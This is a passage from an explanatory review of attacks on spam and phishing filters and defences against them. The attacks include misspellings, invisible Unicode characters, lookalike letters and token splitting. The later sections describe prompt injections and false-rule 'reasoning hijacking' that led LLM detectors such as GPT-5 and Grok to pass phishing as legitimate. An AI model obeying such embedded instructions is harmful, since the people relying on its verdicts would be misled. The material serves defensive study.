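Hotoğlu and colleagues also gave the classifiers trained on Enron mail 1,000 new emails written by the language model GPT-3.5. Half were spam, such as offers of a free holiday, and half were ordinary messages, such as thank-you notes and project updates. The table of results has the same problem with its headings. With the same correction, it shows the following:

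| Classifier | Spam caught, of 500 | Ham marked as spam, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 428 | 472 |
| LSTM with attention | 370 | 472 |
| Convolutional | 360 | 465 |
| Dense | 287 | 465 |
| Transformer | 358 | 462 |
| DistilBERT | 220 | 10 |

Hotoğlu and colleagues read these numbers the other way round and conclude that the LSTM missed most of the spam. On their reading, DistilBERT caught 490 of the 500 spam messages but marked 280 legitimate ones as spam. On the corrected reading, the LSTM marked 900 of the 1,000 messages as spam, including a larger share of the legitimate messages than of the spam. This is easier to explain, because the legitimate mail in the Enron collection comes from a single company, and a classifier that has seen no other legitimate mail may treat anything unfamiliar as spam.

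Nobody altered these emails to fool a classifier, so the experiment measures how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar mail, not how well they resist an attack. DistilBERT's earlier training on general text may be why it recognised nearly all the new ham, but it still missed more than half of some very obvious spam. A provider that trains on current mail from many users should have less trouble with both ham and spam.

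### Whether the altered message is still spam

Replacing a word with an unknown token removes it from the message. If the loan message loses "loan" and "offer", the recipient can't tell what the sender is selling, and a classifier that accepts it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam, and that an attack may have to change too many words to be practical. Inserting letters leaves the reader more of the original word, but at the 30% level used in the experiment, "localhost" became "loscahblhost". The researchers also removed links, numbers and punctuation from all the mail before training, so the experiment couldn't show whether a disguised message would still work as spam.

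*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks designed to keep the text looking the same, such as DeepWordBug, from those designed to keep its meaning, such as TextFooler. Synonym attacks produce correctly spelled words but can change a message's meaning.

Jin and colleagues had people check some of TextFooler's output and reported that it kept the original meaning and was grammatically acceptable. The judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or somewhere in between. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to this kind of question because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. It recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, and gives examples of film reviews altered by TextFooler that fail to preserve meaning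 or grammar.

Automatic checks can also miss changes in meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that many supposedly successful attacks changed the meaning of the text, and that the programs used to measure similarity had trouble recognising antonyms. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so a program that learns from context may treat "free" and "costly" as close substitutes. Replacing "free" with "costly" might get an advertisement past a classifier, but it would ruin the offer. The paper proposes a "real" attack success rate that accounts for the quality of the altered texts.

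Stricter rules on word replacement can leave very few successful attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to replace whole words in film reviews. They required a similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words, compared with TextFooler's 0.7, and ruled out replacing a word with another form of itself. With one or two replacements, the attack succeeded on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. TextFooler could change as many words as it needed, and Jin and colleagues used different classifiers, so the stricter rules account for only part of the difference in success rates.

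Researchers disagree about whether an attack has to go unnoticed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that a practical attack must be imperceptible and preserve both grammar and meaning, because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and faulty syntax. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?*, argue that attacks on security systems don't have to meet this standard.

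For spam, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument about the reader, because the recipient never sees the original message and the disguised version doesn't have to resemble it. The survey's point about software still applies, since a filter can correct misspellings or learn to treat them as evidence of spam.

How much a spammer can alter a message also depends on the kind of spam. An advertisement for cheap loans may still work with some clumsy synonyms, since its readers don't expect elegant prose. A fake message from the recipient's bank has to look like the bank's own mail, and each misspelling makes it less convincing.

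Ebrahimi and colleagues provide the best evidence here on how readers cope. They asked people to sort 600 news items by topic, half of them altered by HotFlip. Participants' median accuracy was 87.5% on the original items and 85.7% on the altered ones, although every altered item had fooled the classifier. People could therefore still understand the text well enough to identify its topic. But recognising that an article is about sport is much easier than deciding whether to trust a stranger's loan offer, and the experiment did not test whether odd spelling makes readers suspicious.

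## Experiments with invisible characters, lookalike letters and token splitting

A misspelling or an odd synonym may make readers suspicious. A spammer can avoid this by altering the stored text in ways that don't show on the screen.

### From the screen to the tokens

Unicode, the standard behind almost all modern text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "a" is 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072. A mail program looks up each code point in a font and draws the matching shape, but a classifier's tokeniser works directly from the code points, so two messages that look identical can produce different tokens.

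Suppose a spammer inserts a zero-width space (code point 8203) in the middle of "loan". The character is invisible, so the recipient still sees "loan". But the word now consists of five code points (108, 111, 8203, 97 and 110), so a rule that searches for the four letters in a row no longer matches it.

The effect of inserting an invisible character into "loan" depends on the tokeniser. If it splits text only at ordinary spaces, the result is one unfamiliar word. If it splits words into smaller pieces, it may produce "lo", an unknown token and "an". If it deletes invisible characters first, it produces "loan" and the trick fails. In a naive Bayes filter, either of the first two results has the same effect as misspelling "loan", as long as the new tokens are neutral.

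In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) added two invisible characters to the sentence "And I think about my father", one of them after "fat". A Facebook translation model then produced a French sentence about worrying over body fat.

Unicode also has a set of invisible tag characters, one for each basic Latin letter, digit and punctuation mark. Each tag character's code point is that of the ordinary character plus 917,504, so the tag version of "a" (97) is 917,601. Tag characters are now used mainly in a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's. A spammer can split words with them, or spell out whole sentences that a program can decode but the reader can't see. Spammers used them in a 2026 campaign.

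### Four kinds of hidden change

Boucher and colleagues tested four methods:

- **Invisible characters:** The attacker inserts zero-width characters between or inside words.
- **Lookalikes:** The attacker replaces a letter with one from another alphabet that has the same shape.
- **Reordering:** Unicode has control characters for mixing right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic, with left-to-right ones. The attacker stores letters in the wrong order and uses these controls to display them in the right one. In one example, the screen showed the account number 1234 and the translation said 4321.
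- **Deletions:** The attacker adds a letter followed by a backspace, which removes the letter from the display but not from the stored text.

For each text, their program started with 32 random sets of changes and spent up to ten rounds recombining those that most affected the model's output. Testing each version once would take about 350 queries, while TextFooler would need about 1,000 for a 200-word email.

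They attacked five open-source models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Google's Perspective, which detects toxic comments. None of the eight was a spam filter. The more changes they allowed, the worse the models generally did. They concluded that one change could significantly reduce a model's performance and that three could make most models useless. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. For the sentence about the father, the score fell from 100 to 19.3 with one invisible character, 12.4 with two and 1.9 with three.

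The table gives the best results against four of the open-source models with up to five changes.

| Task | Model | Best result for the attacker | Did invisible characters work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | Performance down by up to 75% | No |
| Judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | 80.0% received the label the attacker wanted | Yes |
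| Finding names | BERT | 90.2% had at least one token with the label the attacker wanted | No |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT | 79.2% received the label the attacker wanted | No |

The 80.0% success rate for RoBERTa somewhat overstates the attack's strength. The attacker tried to obtain each of three labels in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any change. If all of those succeeded, the attack forced a wrong label in about 70% of the other attempts. When the attacker could see the model's label but not its scores, the best overall success rate was still 79.6%. This is a problem for spam filtering because spammers usually see only whether a message reached the inbox.

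Invisible characters failed against three of the models. Boucher and colleagues thought this was because the training data contained them or because the tokeniser ignored them, and they considered the second explanation more likely for at least the toxic comment classifier. BERT's standard tokeniser does delete invisible characters. It also deletes backspaces, but it keeps the extra letters the backspaces were supposed to remove, so this cleaning doesn't stop the deletion attack.

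A hidden change is useful to a spammer only if it survives delivery and the recipient's software displays it as intended. Boucher and colleagues tested their reordering method in Chromium, the browser Chrome is based on, but not in mail programs. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked which changes survived delivery by text message and used only those, but they did not check email delivery.

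Evidence from spam filters is less alarming. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ozkan and colleagues in which splitting and disguising words had only limited effects on naive Bayes and support vector machine filters, while adding or substituting words greatly reduced their accuracy. One likely reason is that hiding a spam word only removes its contribution to the score. If the spammer hides both "loan" and "offer", the loan message's score falls to 0, and only adding good words can lower it further. That can matter if the headers or links also count against the message.

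### Letters that look roughly alike

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2021), in *Unicode Evil*, allowed changes that a reader can notice. Their program, EvilText, replaces letters with similarly shaped characters, including accented ones, as in "bâd". To find these characters, they trained one neural network to recognise handwritten letters and another to compress images of them, then used both to compare Unicode characters with the English alphabet. EvilText can replace every letter in a text or only those in emotionally loaded words, taken from a published list. It does not query the target classifier, and it altered 10,662 short film reviews in about two seconds.

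The table shows how often EvilText changed the verdict on toxic and harmless comments. FastText represents a word using pieces of that word.

| Classifier | All letters replaced: toxic / harmless | Loaded words only: toxic / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.99% / 0% | 94.76% / 1.88% |
| Convolutional network | 99.69% / 0.25% | 91.68% / 4.13% |
| LSTM | 60.56% / 36.52% | 72.22% / 12.76% |
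| FastText | 21.11% / 76.82% | 31.61% / 76.65% |

When EvilText replaced every letter, the two rates for each classifier added up to between 97% and 100%. This would happen if the classifier could no longer tell toxic comments from harmless ones and labelled both in the same proportions. Logistic regression labelled almost every comment harmless, while FastText labelled most comments toxic. The attack therefore helps a spammer only if the filter classifies unreadable text as ham. A filter trained on the Enron collection might classify it as spam, since most of the unknown tokens in that collection were in spam.

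Replacing only the loaded words leaves the classifier more unaltered text to use. To do this, a spammer would need a similar list of words typical of spam. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos did not test EvilText on email or on Transformers such as BERT.

In a test, 51 participants wrote out the original wording of 14 altered texts, and all of them got it right. They rated the texts "easy" or "very easy" 91.5% of the time, but only 62.7% of the time for the hardest text, in which every letter had been changed. A recipient could therefore read a loan offer altered this way, but would notice the strange lettering.

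Exact lookalikes avoid that problem, and an attacker needs very few different ones. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) tested a RoBERTa classifier that recognises text written by language models. Replacing every "e" and "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike cut the share of machine-written text it caught to 0.26%. Replacing vowels reduced detection more than replacing the same proportion of consonants. The attack also worked on other detectors, but a filter could easily spot so many Cyrillic letters in an English message.

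*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the methods of Boucher and colleagues to attack a BERT model that checks claims against evidence. The attack's search often altered names and main verbs, which the claim depended on. In spam, the equivalent words are probably those that describe the offer, because a classifier relies on them most.

### One extra letter

Some tokenisers, including DistilBERT's, split unfamiliar words into pieces, and an attacker can try to make them split a word in the wrong place. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) did this in *The TokenBreak Attack* by adding letters to words. A person or language model can still understand the altered text, but the classifier meant to block it gets misleading tokens. They listed spam, toxic text and prompt injection among the possible uses of the attack.

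In the experiments, the attack worked on models with two common kinds of tokeniser, WordPiece and byte pair encoding (BPE), but not on those with a third, Unigram. The difference comes from how each tokeniser splits a word into pieces. Suppose the vocabulary contains "loan", "flo", "an" and all the single letters, and the attacker writes "floan".

WordPiece starts at the left and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches, so it splits "floan" into "flo" and "an", and the classifier never receives "loan". BPE starts with single letters and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, learned from how often pairs occurred in its training text. The extra letter can cause an early join that prevents "loan" from forming.

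Unigram gives each piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest product. If "f" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "loan" 1 in 10,000, splitting "floan" into "f" and "loan" scores 1 in 10 million. If "flo" has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and "an" 1 in 1,000, splitting it into "flo" and "an" scores only 1 in 50 million, so Unigram keeps "loan" whole. But if "flo" were ten times as common, the second split would score 1 in 5 million and Unigram would choose it instead.

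Developers normally keep the tokeniser that comes with a pre-trained model, so the model's family largely determines whether it is vulnerable. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece and RoBERTa uses BPE, while DeBERTa-v3 uses Unigram.

Evans and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, and they ran the tests themselves. Salman and colleagues cite earlier research that gives HiddenLayer's explanation some indirect support, though it doesn't replicate the attack. That research found that the choice of tokeniser had the most influence on whether altered texts that fool one model also fool another, ahead of the network's architecture.

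Salman and colleagues used the same finding to build a defence. They combined classifiers with different architectures and tokenisers, and tested a rule that let a minority of them mark a message as spam. An altered word then has to fool nearly all the classifiers. This made the combination much more robust, but the versions that caught the most spam also produced more false positives.

### Cleaning the text first

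A filter can undo many hidden changes before the text reaches the classifier. The standard procedure, Unicode normalisation, converts different encodings of the same character to a single form. A broader version, NFKC, also turns decorative letters, such as bold mathematical ones, into ordinary letters. Neither version turns a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because they are different letters, and neither removes a zero-width space.

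Lookalike letters need a separate table. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters intended to look the same and another of characters that people commonly confuse. If a filter used these lists to replace every Cyrillic lookalike with a Latin letter, it would turn ordinary Russian words into a mixture of two alphabets. It could replace lookalikes only in words that already mix alphabets, but it would then miss a word such as "peace" written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos suggested using their own table in reverse, but did not test how well that works. A spelling checker did not affect the versions of their attack that used lookalikes.

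The obvious defence against invisible characters is to delete them, but the filter needs a long enough list. Boucher and colleagues used three zero-width characters, while *Fall of Giants* (2021), which attacked commercial text services in a similar way, identified 24 that an attacker could use. To handle reordering and deletions, the filter has to apply the control characters as a screen would, rather than just remove them, by putting the letters in their displayed order and dropping any followed by a backspace.

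Some languages need the invisible characters that a filter might delete. The zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise connect, and Persian uses it inside many common words. Several Indian scripts use the zero-width joiner to control the shapes of letters, and it also joins the parts of some emoji, such as those of families. Deleting these characters from delivered mail would damage the text for the reader.

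The filter can avoid this by cleaning only the copy it gives to the classifier. The classifier may still make errors, because if it learned from properly written Persian, it will not recognise some words without their non-joiners. The provider therefore needs to clean the training mail in the same way. Counting every invisible character as evidence of spam would be a worse mistake, because people who write Persian correctly would then get more false positives than people who write English. A filter could instead look for a zero-width space between two Latin letters, where it has little legitimate use.

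Text still needs cleaning even when a classifier has been trained on altered examples. Salman and colleagues found that this training protected classifiers well against other changes of the same kind, but much less against lookalikes held out of the training data.

### Reading the message as an image

A filter can also render the message as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it back into text, so that the classifier receives roughly what the recipient sees. Boucher and colleagues tested this against Facebook's translation model with 500 altered sentences for each attack method. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used lookalike letters.

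The OCR defence works with existing models without retraining, but OCR makes mistakes even on normal text. It lowered the translation model's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Boucher and colleagues measured this on plain text in a single font, and they had tuned the OCR program to that font. Email uses many fonts, colours and layouts, so OCR might make more errors there. A filter would also have to render and read every message, though a provider could reduce this work by using OCR only on messages that contain unusual characters.

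### RETVec

RETVec, the front end Google added to Gmail's spam classifier, tolerates altered words instead of trying to restore them. It has no vocabulary. It encodes each character's code point as 24 binary digits and allows 16 characters per word, so each word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 numbers. A small neural network then reduces these to the 256 numbers that the classifier receives.

Swapping in a lookalike therefore changes the input only slightly. The binary code points of the Latin and Cyrillic "a" differ in four digits, so swapping one for the other in "loan" changes four of the 384 numbers. With a fixed vocabulary, the same swap could turn the word into an unknown token. Inserting a character changes more of the numbers because it shifts every later letter by one place.

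The small network learns to ignore such differences. Google trained it on 88.8 million words from 157 languages and 8.9 million random strings, with 20 copies of each, most with typing errors. The training rewarded the network for giving similar numbers to versions of the same word and different numbers to different words. The errors affected at most a quarter of a word's characters, so the training data would have included "loan" with one error but not with all four letters replaced, as in EvilText's strongest attack. Because RETVec uses only 16 characters of each word, a filter should still delete long runs of invisible characters beforehand.

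*RETVec* reports that classifiers with this front end were up to 15% more resilient than those with other front ends when 20% of the words contained typing errors, and over 10% less susceptible to character-level attacks. On unaltered text, they averaged 88.0% accuracy across four datasets and three kinds of network, compared with 87.1% for splitting at spaces, 85.8% for SentencePiece (a common subword tokeniser) and 84.4% for BPE. With convolutional networks, however, splitting at spaces did better, at 87.6% against 85.9%. The datasets contained news, reviews and short commands, but no spam.

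RETVec doesn't require a filter to remove characters that other languages need, and it outperformed the alternatives by a wider margin in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Its main drawback is that it needs more computing time on ordinary processors. Converting one collection of product reviews took 4,789 seconds of processor time, compared with 1,087 for SentencePiece. With a graphics processor, RETVec finished in 290 seconds, compared with 870.

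Google's own researchers ran these tests. The improvements Google reported in Gmail come from comparing the new RETVec classifier with the old one on spam and legitimate mail in general. That comparison doesn't separate resistance to altered words from the benefit of a more accurate classifier, so it can't show how much harder RETVec made it for spammers to get disguised messages through.

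## Experiments with language models as detectors and as writers of spam

An administrator can use a general language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, to detect spam, and a spammer can use one to write it.

### Instructions and message in one input

To turn a language model into a detector, an administrator writes a prompt with a gap for the message. A program pastes each email into the gap, and the model continues the text with a label. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three such prompts. The "zero-shot" prompt asked only for one of two labels, phishing or safe. The structured prompt also listed five things to consider, including an urgent tone, suspicious links and requests for sensitive information. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to go through a similar list step by step before answering.

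The model processes the instructions and the message as a single sequence of tokens. As Liu, Tang and Tung explain in *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), it therefore struggles to tell the administrator's instructions from text that someone else wrote. This gives spammers an option they don't have against a classifier that only calculates a score:

| Attack | What the program receives | Intended effect |
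|---|---|---|
| Good-word attack on a learned classifier | [loan offer] [words typical of ham] | A lower spam score |
| Prompt injection against a language model | [instructions] [loan offer] [text posing as an instruction] | A verdict that follows the wrong instruction |

In a good-word attack, the spammer must add enough words typical of ham to outweigh words like "loan" and "offer". A prompt injection may need only one sentence, however suspicious the rest of the message is, because a model that follows the injected instruction no longer classifies the message by its content. The spammer also doesn't need to know which words the filter associates with ham. But the injection fails if the model ignores it, and an instruction to classify the message as ham can itself look suspicious.

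### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

A language model fine-tuned to give only a spam or ham verdict receives no instructions for an injection to override, but an attacker can still try to shift its score. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested such attacks on two long-superseded models, BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). After fine-tuning, each model correctly classified nearly 99% of unaltered Enron mail.

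Tang and Li used a transfer attack. They trained a support vector machine on word frequencies and adjusted the frequencies in spam messages until its classification of them changed. They kept the words whose frequencies had changed most and that appeared only in ham. This gave them 11 words for the Enron collection, which they inserted into spam either as a bare list or as a made-up sentence. The table shows how much of the spam the two models then missed.

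| Position of the added words | GPT-2, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words added | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Start of the message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| End of the message | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

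Tang and Li cut every message to 32 tokens, which could explain the effect of position more simply than their own account, that language models use early text as context for what follows. A tokeniser splits unusual words into several pieces, so the 11 words may have taken up most of the 32 tokens. The models would then have read hardly any of the spam when the words came first. If the words came at the end of a long message, they would have been cut off. The 100% figures are therefore poor evidence about a classifier that reads whole messages. Some of the words, such as "enrononline", were also peculiar to one company, so a spammer would have to know whose mail the filter was trained on.

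In the same study, Tang and Li report a "data poisoning" attack in which they trained each model on one collection and tested it on another, without planting any training data. BERT trained on Ling-Spam missed 19.3% of Enron's spam and marked 40.1% of its legitimate mail as spam. BERT trained on Enron mail caught all the spam in a collection of text messages but also flagged 79.9% of the legitimate ones. Like the test by Hotoğlu and colleagues with 1,000 AI-written emails, this measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar messages, not whether an attacker can corrupt its training.

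### Prompt injection against three language models

Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded, against a set of attacks they called LLM-PEA. They first gave the models 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails with the structured prompt. GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude 94% and Grok-3 88%.

A second set contained 20 phishing and 180 legitimate emails, which is closer to the mix in real mail. On this set, the prompt's wording greatly affected precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing. GPT-4o's precision was 58.3% with the structured prompt and 76.0% with the zero-shot prompt. Grok-3's precision was 71.4% with the zero-shot prompt but 34.3% with the structured prompt, so about two in three of the messages it flagged with the structured prompt were legitimate. These figures are rough, because Hasan and colleagues describe the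 tests as single-pass, yet some of the detection rates, such as 97.5%, are impossible in one pass over 20 messages.

In the first injection test, each of the 1,000 phishing emails contained an added sentence claiming that the model's task had changed. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of these emails, Claude 1.3% and Grok-3 12.3%, and the researchers reported these as attack success rates. But they gave no figures for the same phishing emails without the added sentence. In the earlier test on 2,000 emails, the models made about 100, 120 and 240 errors, while with the injection they missed 42, 13 and 123 phishing emails. Ordinary errors could account for every miss, so this test can't show that the injection worked.

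The second test used six kinds of injection. Some gave the model a direct order, while others claimed to come from a supervisor or said that security software had verified the email. The researchers added each of them to 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had already rewritten in more professional language. They had also tested the rewritten emails without injections, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Missed after rewriting alone | Missed after rewriting and injection |
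|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 (4.2%) | 13 of 1,134 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 (12.7%) | 33 of 1,134 (2.9%) |
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 (0%) | 18 of 1,134 (1.6%) |

GPT-4o and Claude missed a smaller share of the phishing when it contained an injection, and only Grok-3 missed a larger share. Legitimate mail seldom includes instructions on how to classify it, so the injection probably made the phishing easier to recognize. Hasan and colleagues don't make this comparison. They conclude that attacks succeeded 10–40% of the time, although the highest attack success rate they report is 12.7%.

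### Translated mail

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether translation helps phishing get through. They used a language model to translate a sample of English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. After they removed unsuitable messages, each version contained 170 legitimate emails and only nine phishing emails. The table converts their percentages back into message counts.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
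|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: phishing caught / ham flagged | 8 / 17 | 8 / 22 | 8 / 24 | 9 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: phishing caught / ham flagged | 8 / 4 | 9 / 52 | 9 / 29 | 9 / 42 |
| Grok-3: phishing caught / ham flagged | 9 / 41 | 9 / 75 | 9 / 76 | 9 / 70 |

On the English mail, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 89.9%, but only 8 of the 25 messages it flagged were phishing, a precision of 32.0%. Labeling every message safe would have given an accuracy of 95.0%.

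Translating the phishing emails did not help them evade detection in this test. No model missed more than one of the nine in any language, and Claude caught one more in translation than in English. Nine emails are too few to settle the matter, since catching eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 52% to nearly 100%. The change in false positives is much clearer. Claude flagged 2.4% of the legitimate mail in English and 30.6% in Bangla, which would make it unusable for people who write in Bangla. Some of the increase may come from the translation itself, because machine-translated mail can contain odd phrasing that a detector treats as a sign of fraud. The experiment included no mail originally written in these languages.

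### Newer models and phishing websites

The best evidence that prompt injection can defeat a phishing detector comes from tests on websites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) copied the login pages of ten well-known companies and put 25 different injections in eight places on each page, including hidden text, comments in the code and images. They gave each model the page's code, its address and a screenshot. Without injections, every model recognised all ten pages as phishing in five trials, so the failures with injections are much easier to attribute to the attack than those in LLM-PEA.

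| Measure and prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Attack success, detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Attack success, InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| False positives, short prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| False positives, InjectDefuser | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

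The researchers' own defence, InjectDefuser, marks the start and end of the page's content with identifiers an attacker can't predict. It tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence and to ignore any instructions there. It also looks up the real domains of the company named on the page and checks that the model's answer has the required format. It stopped all but 5 of 2,000 attacks with GPT-5, without increasing false positives. With Gemma, it cut successful attacks by less than half and flagged a quarter of 250 legitimate websites.

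The injections also worked on 25 real phishing pages, all of which the models had recognised before the attack. Against GPT-5, they succeeded 52.0% of the time with the short prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. A larger share of injections got past the defence on real pages than on the copies. The defence also took 3.1 of the 14.7 seconds that GPT-5 needed for each site, a long time for a filter that handles a lot of mail.

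Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't return a usable verdict of phishing. Some injections succeeded by making the model refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format. Such a failure would help a spammer only if the mail filter delivers messages without a verdict, or if its other checks are too weak to stop the message. Gmail delivered mail with a warning when its spam checks failed in January 2026.

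Hidden text and comments generally worked better than text or images on the visible page. An email can also contain hidden text, but whether the model receives it depends on the filter. The Rspamd plugin, for example, sends the model the displayed text, so a spammer would have to put the injection where the recipient might see it, or hide it in a way the plugin doesn't recognise.

These results don't show how often injections would succeed in email, and all four models are from 2025, with newer ones available by the time of the study. But the results weaken the reassuring finding from LLM-PEA, because even GPT-5 followed many of the injections when it had only a short prompt.

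### Keeping the message separate from the instructions

Most defences try to make the model treat the message as data. The simplest ones add reminders to the prompt or repeat the instructions after the message. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from the Enron collection. One attack, which combined several ways of telling the model to abandon its task, changed 100% of the correct verdicts without a defence and between 64.2% and 95.8% with one of the three in place.

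The researchers then tried an attack that contains no orders but gives the model false rules for its assigned task. Their program prompts another language model to list reasons for calling various messages spam and picks reasons that don't apply to the message in question. It then adds text stating that these are the official rules, that the message meets none of them and that it is therefore legitimate. For the loan message, the text might include a rule that spam must have an attachment, followed by a note that the message has none.

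This attack changed 92.7% of the model's correct verdicts without a defence and between 86.9% and 94.2% with one. These rates include legitimate emails that were reclassified as spam, but if the model had correctly classified equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, the attack must have got at least 85% of the recognised spam through in the undefended case. Without the step-by-step check, the success rate fell to 59.2%.

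Other defences change how the model is built or trained. StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, and SecAlign trains the model to ignore commands in the data. Liu and colleagues report that false rules can bypass both. These defences can teach a model not to follow commands in a message, but a spam detector must still base its decision on the message's content, so false statements there can mislead it.

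The websites had the same weakness. The most successful injections claimed that the page was part of a university course or a security exercise. With the short prompt, they worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% of the time on Grok 4 Fast. A model can't check such a claim from the text alone, but a mail filter can compare it with evidence that the spammer controls less easily, such as the reputation of the sending domain.

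*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes *DualView*, a defense that gives an AI agent symbols in place of the original content, so that instructions in the content never reach it. This suits a program that moves or forwards mail without needing to understand it, but a spam detector would lose most of the evidence it has to judge.

Another option is to run a separate classifier that looks for injections before the main model reads the text. *RAISED* (2026) tested agents with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, and replaced any text it flagged with a notice. A spam filter could go further and count the injection as evidence of spam, but it would need to allow for legitimate mail that discusses prompt injection, such as security newsletters. The extra classifier is also a target. *TokenBreak* suggested prompt injection as one use for its attack on tokenisers.

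### Rewriting the whole message

A spammer can also have a language model reword the message instead of giving the detector false instructions or rules. If the model replaces "loan" and "offer" with "financing" and "terms", and the new words are equally frequent in spam and ham, the loan message's naive Bayes score falls from 4.61 to 0, even though the request to fill in the form remains. Unlike TextFooler, a language model can rewrite whole sentences without querying the classifier, and the result usually reads better than the original.

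*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared the words in phishing and legitimate mail, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Phishing emails written by a language model were closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were. This would make them harder for a word-counting filter to recognise, but similar wording alone doesn't show that they get through.

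In LLM-PEA, Hasan and colleagues rewrote phishing emails before they added the injections. They chose emails that all three detectors had caught and told GPT-4o to make the language professional and improve the grammar without changing the meaning or the requests. Claude then missed 12.7% of the emails, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 none. When the researchers retested the originals, Claude also missed one, so a model can change its verdict on an unaltered email. Grok-3's result is less impressive because it flagged 24.1% of the legitimate English emails in the translation test.

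Classifiers trained on older mail seem to have more trouble. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites a study by Afane and colleagues in which rewriting substantially reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, support vector machines and commercial filters. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Utaliyeva and colleagues in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

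Kulal and colleagues' own results were more favourable to the classifiers. They trained five types of classifier with three ways of turning words into numbers, then tested all 15 combinations on 88 phishing emails written by GPT-4o and Llama 3. With ordinary text cleaning, the combinations caught between 67% and 100% of these emails. But the language models wrote the emails from scratch, with instructions to imitate well-known brands and include misleading links, which is a different task from disguising a message the classifier already blocks. The researchers also kept only the most convincing 88 of about 300 phishing attempts, which may have removed emails that were harder for a classifier to recognise. The test included no legitimate mail written by a language model, so it didn't measure whether the classifiers would flag that too.

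### Correcting the text before classification

Kulal and colleagues mainly set out to test two additional cleaning steps, which correct spelling and split words that have been run together. They attacked about 500 phishing emails with programs that misspell words, including DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug disguised more than 96% of the emails that a logistic regression classifier had originally caught. Ordinary cleaning recovered only 15.8% of the disguised emails. Adding the two steps and training the classifier on text cleaned in the same way raised this to 94.2%.

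The researchers ran the spelling corrector only after the attack program had finished, so the 94.2% figure applies to a spammer who doesn't test messages on the complete filter.

On ordinary emails from a later period than the training data, correction raised the F1 score of nine combinations but lowered that of the other six. The highest F1 score was 86.6 without correction and 84.4 with it.

Language models rarely misspell words, so a spelling corrector changes little in the spam they rewrite. On the 88 emails, nine combinations did better with the extra steps and six did worse. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each email the label of the most similar training emails, fell from 93.2% to 46.6%. Training the classifiers on corrected text probably affected the results more than correcting the 88 emails did.

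### A newer detector and ordinary spam

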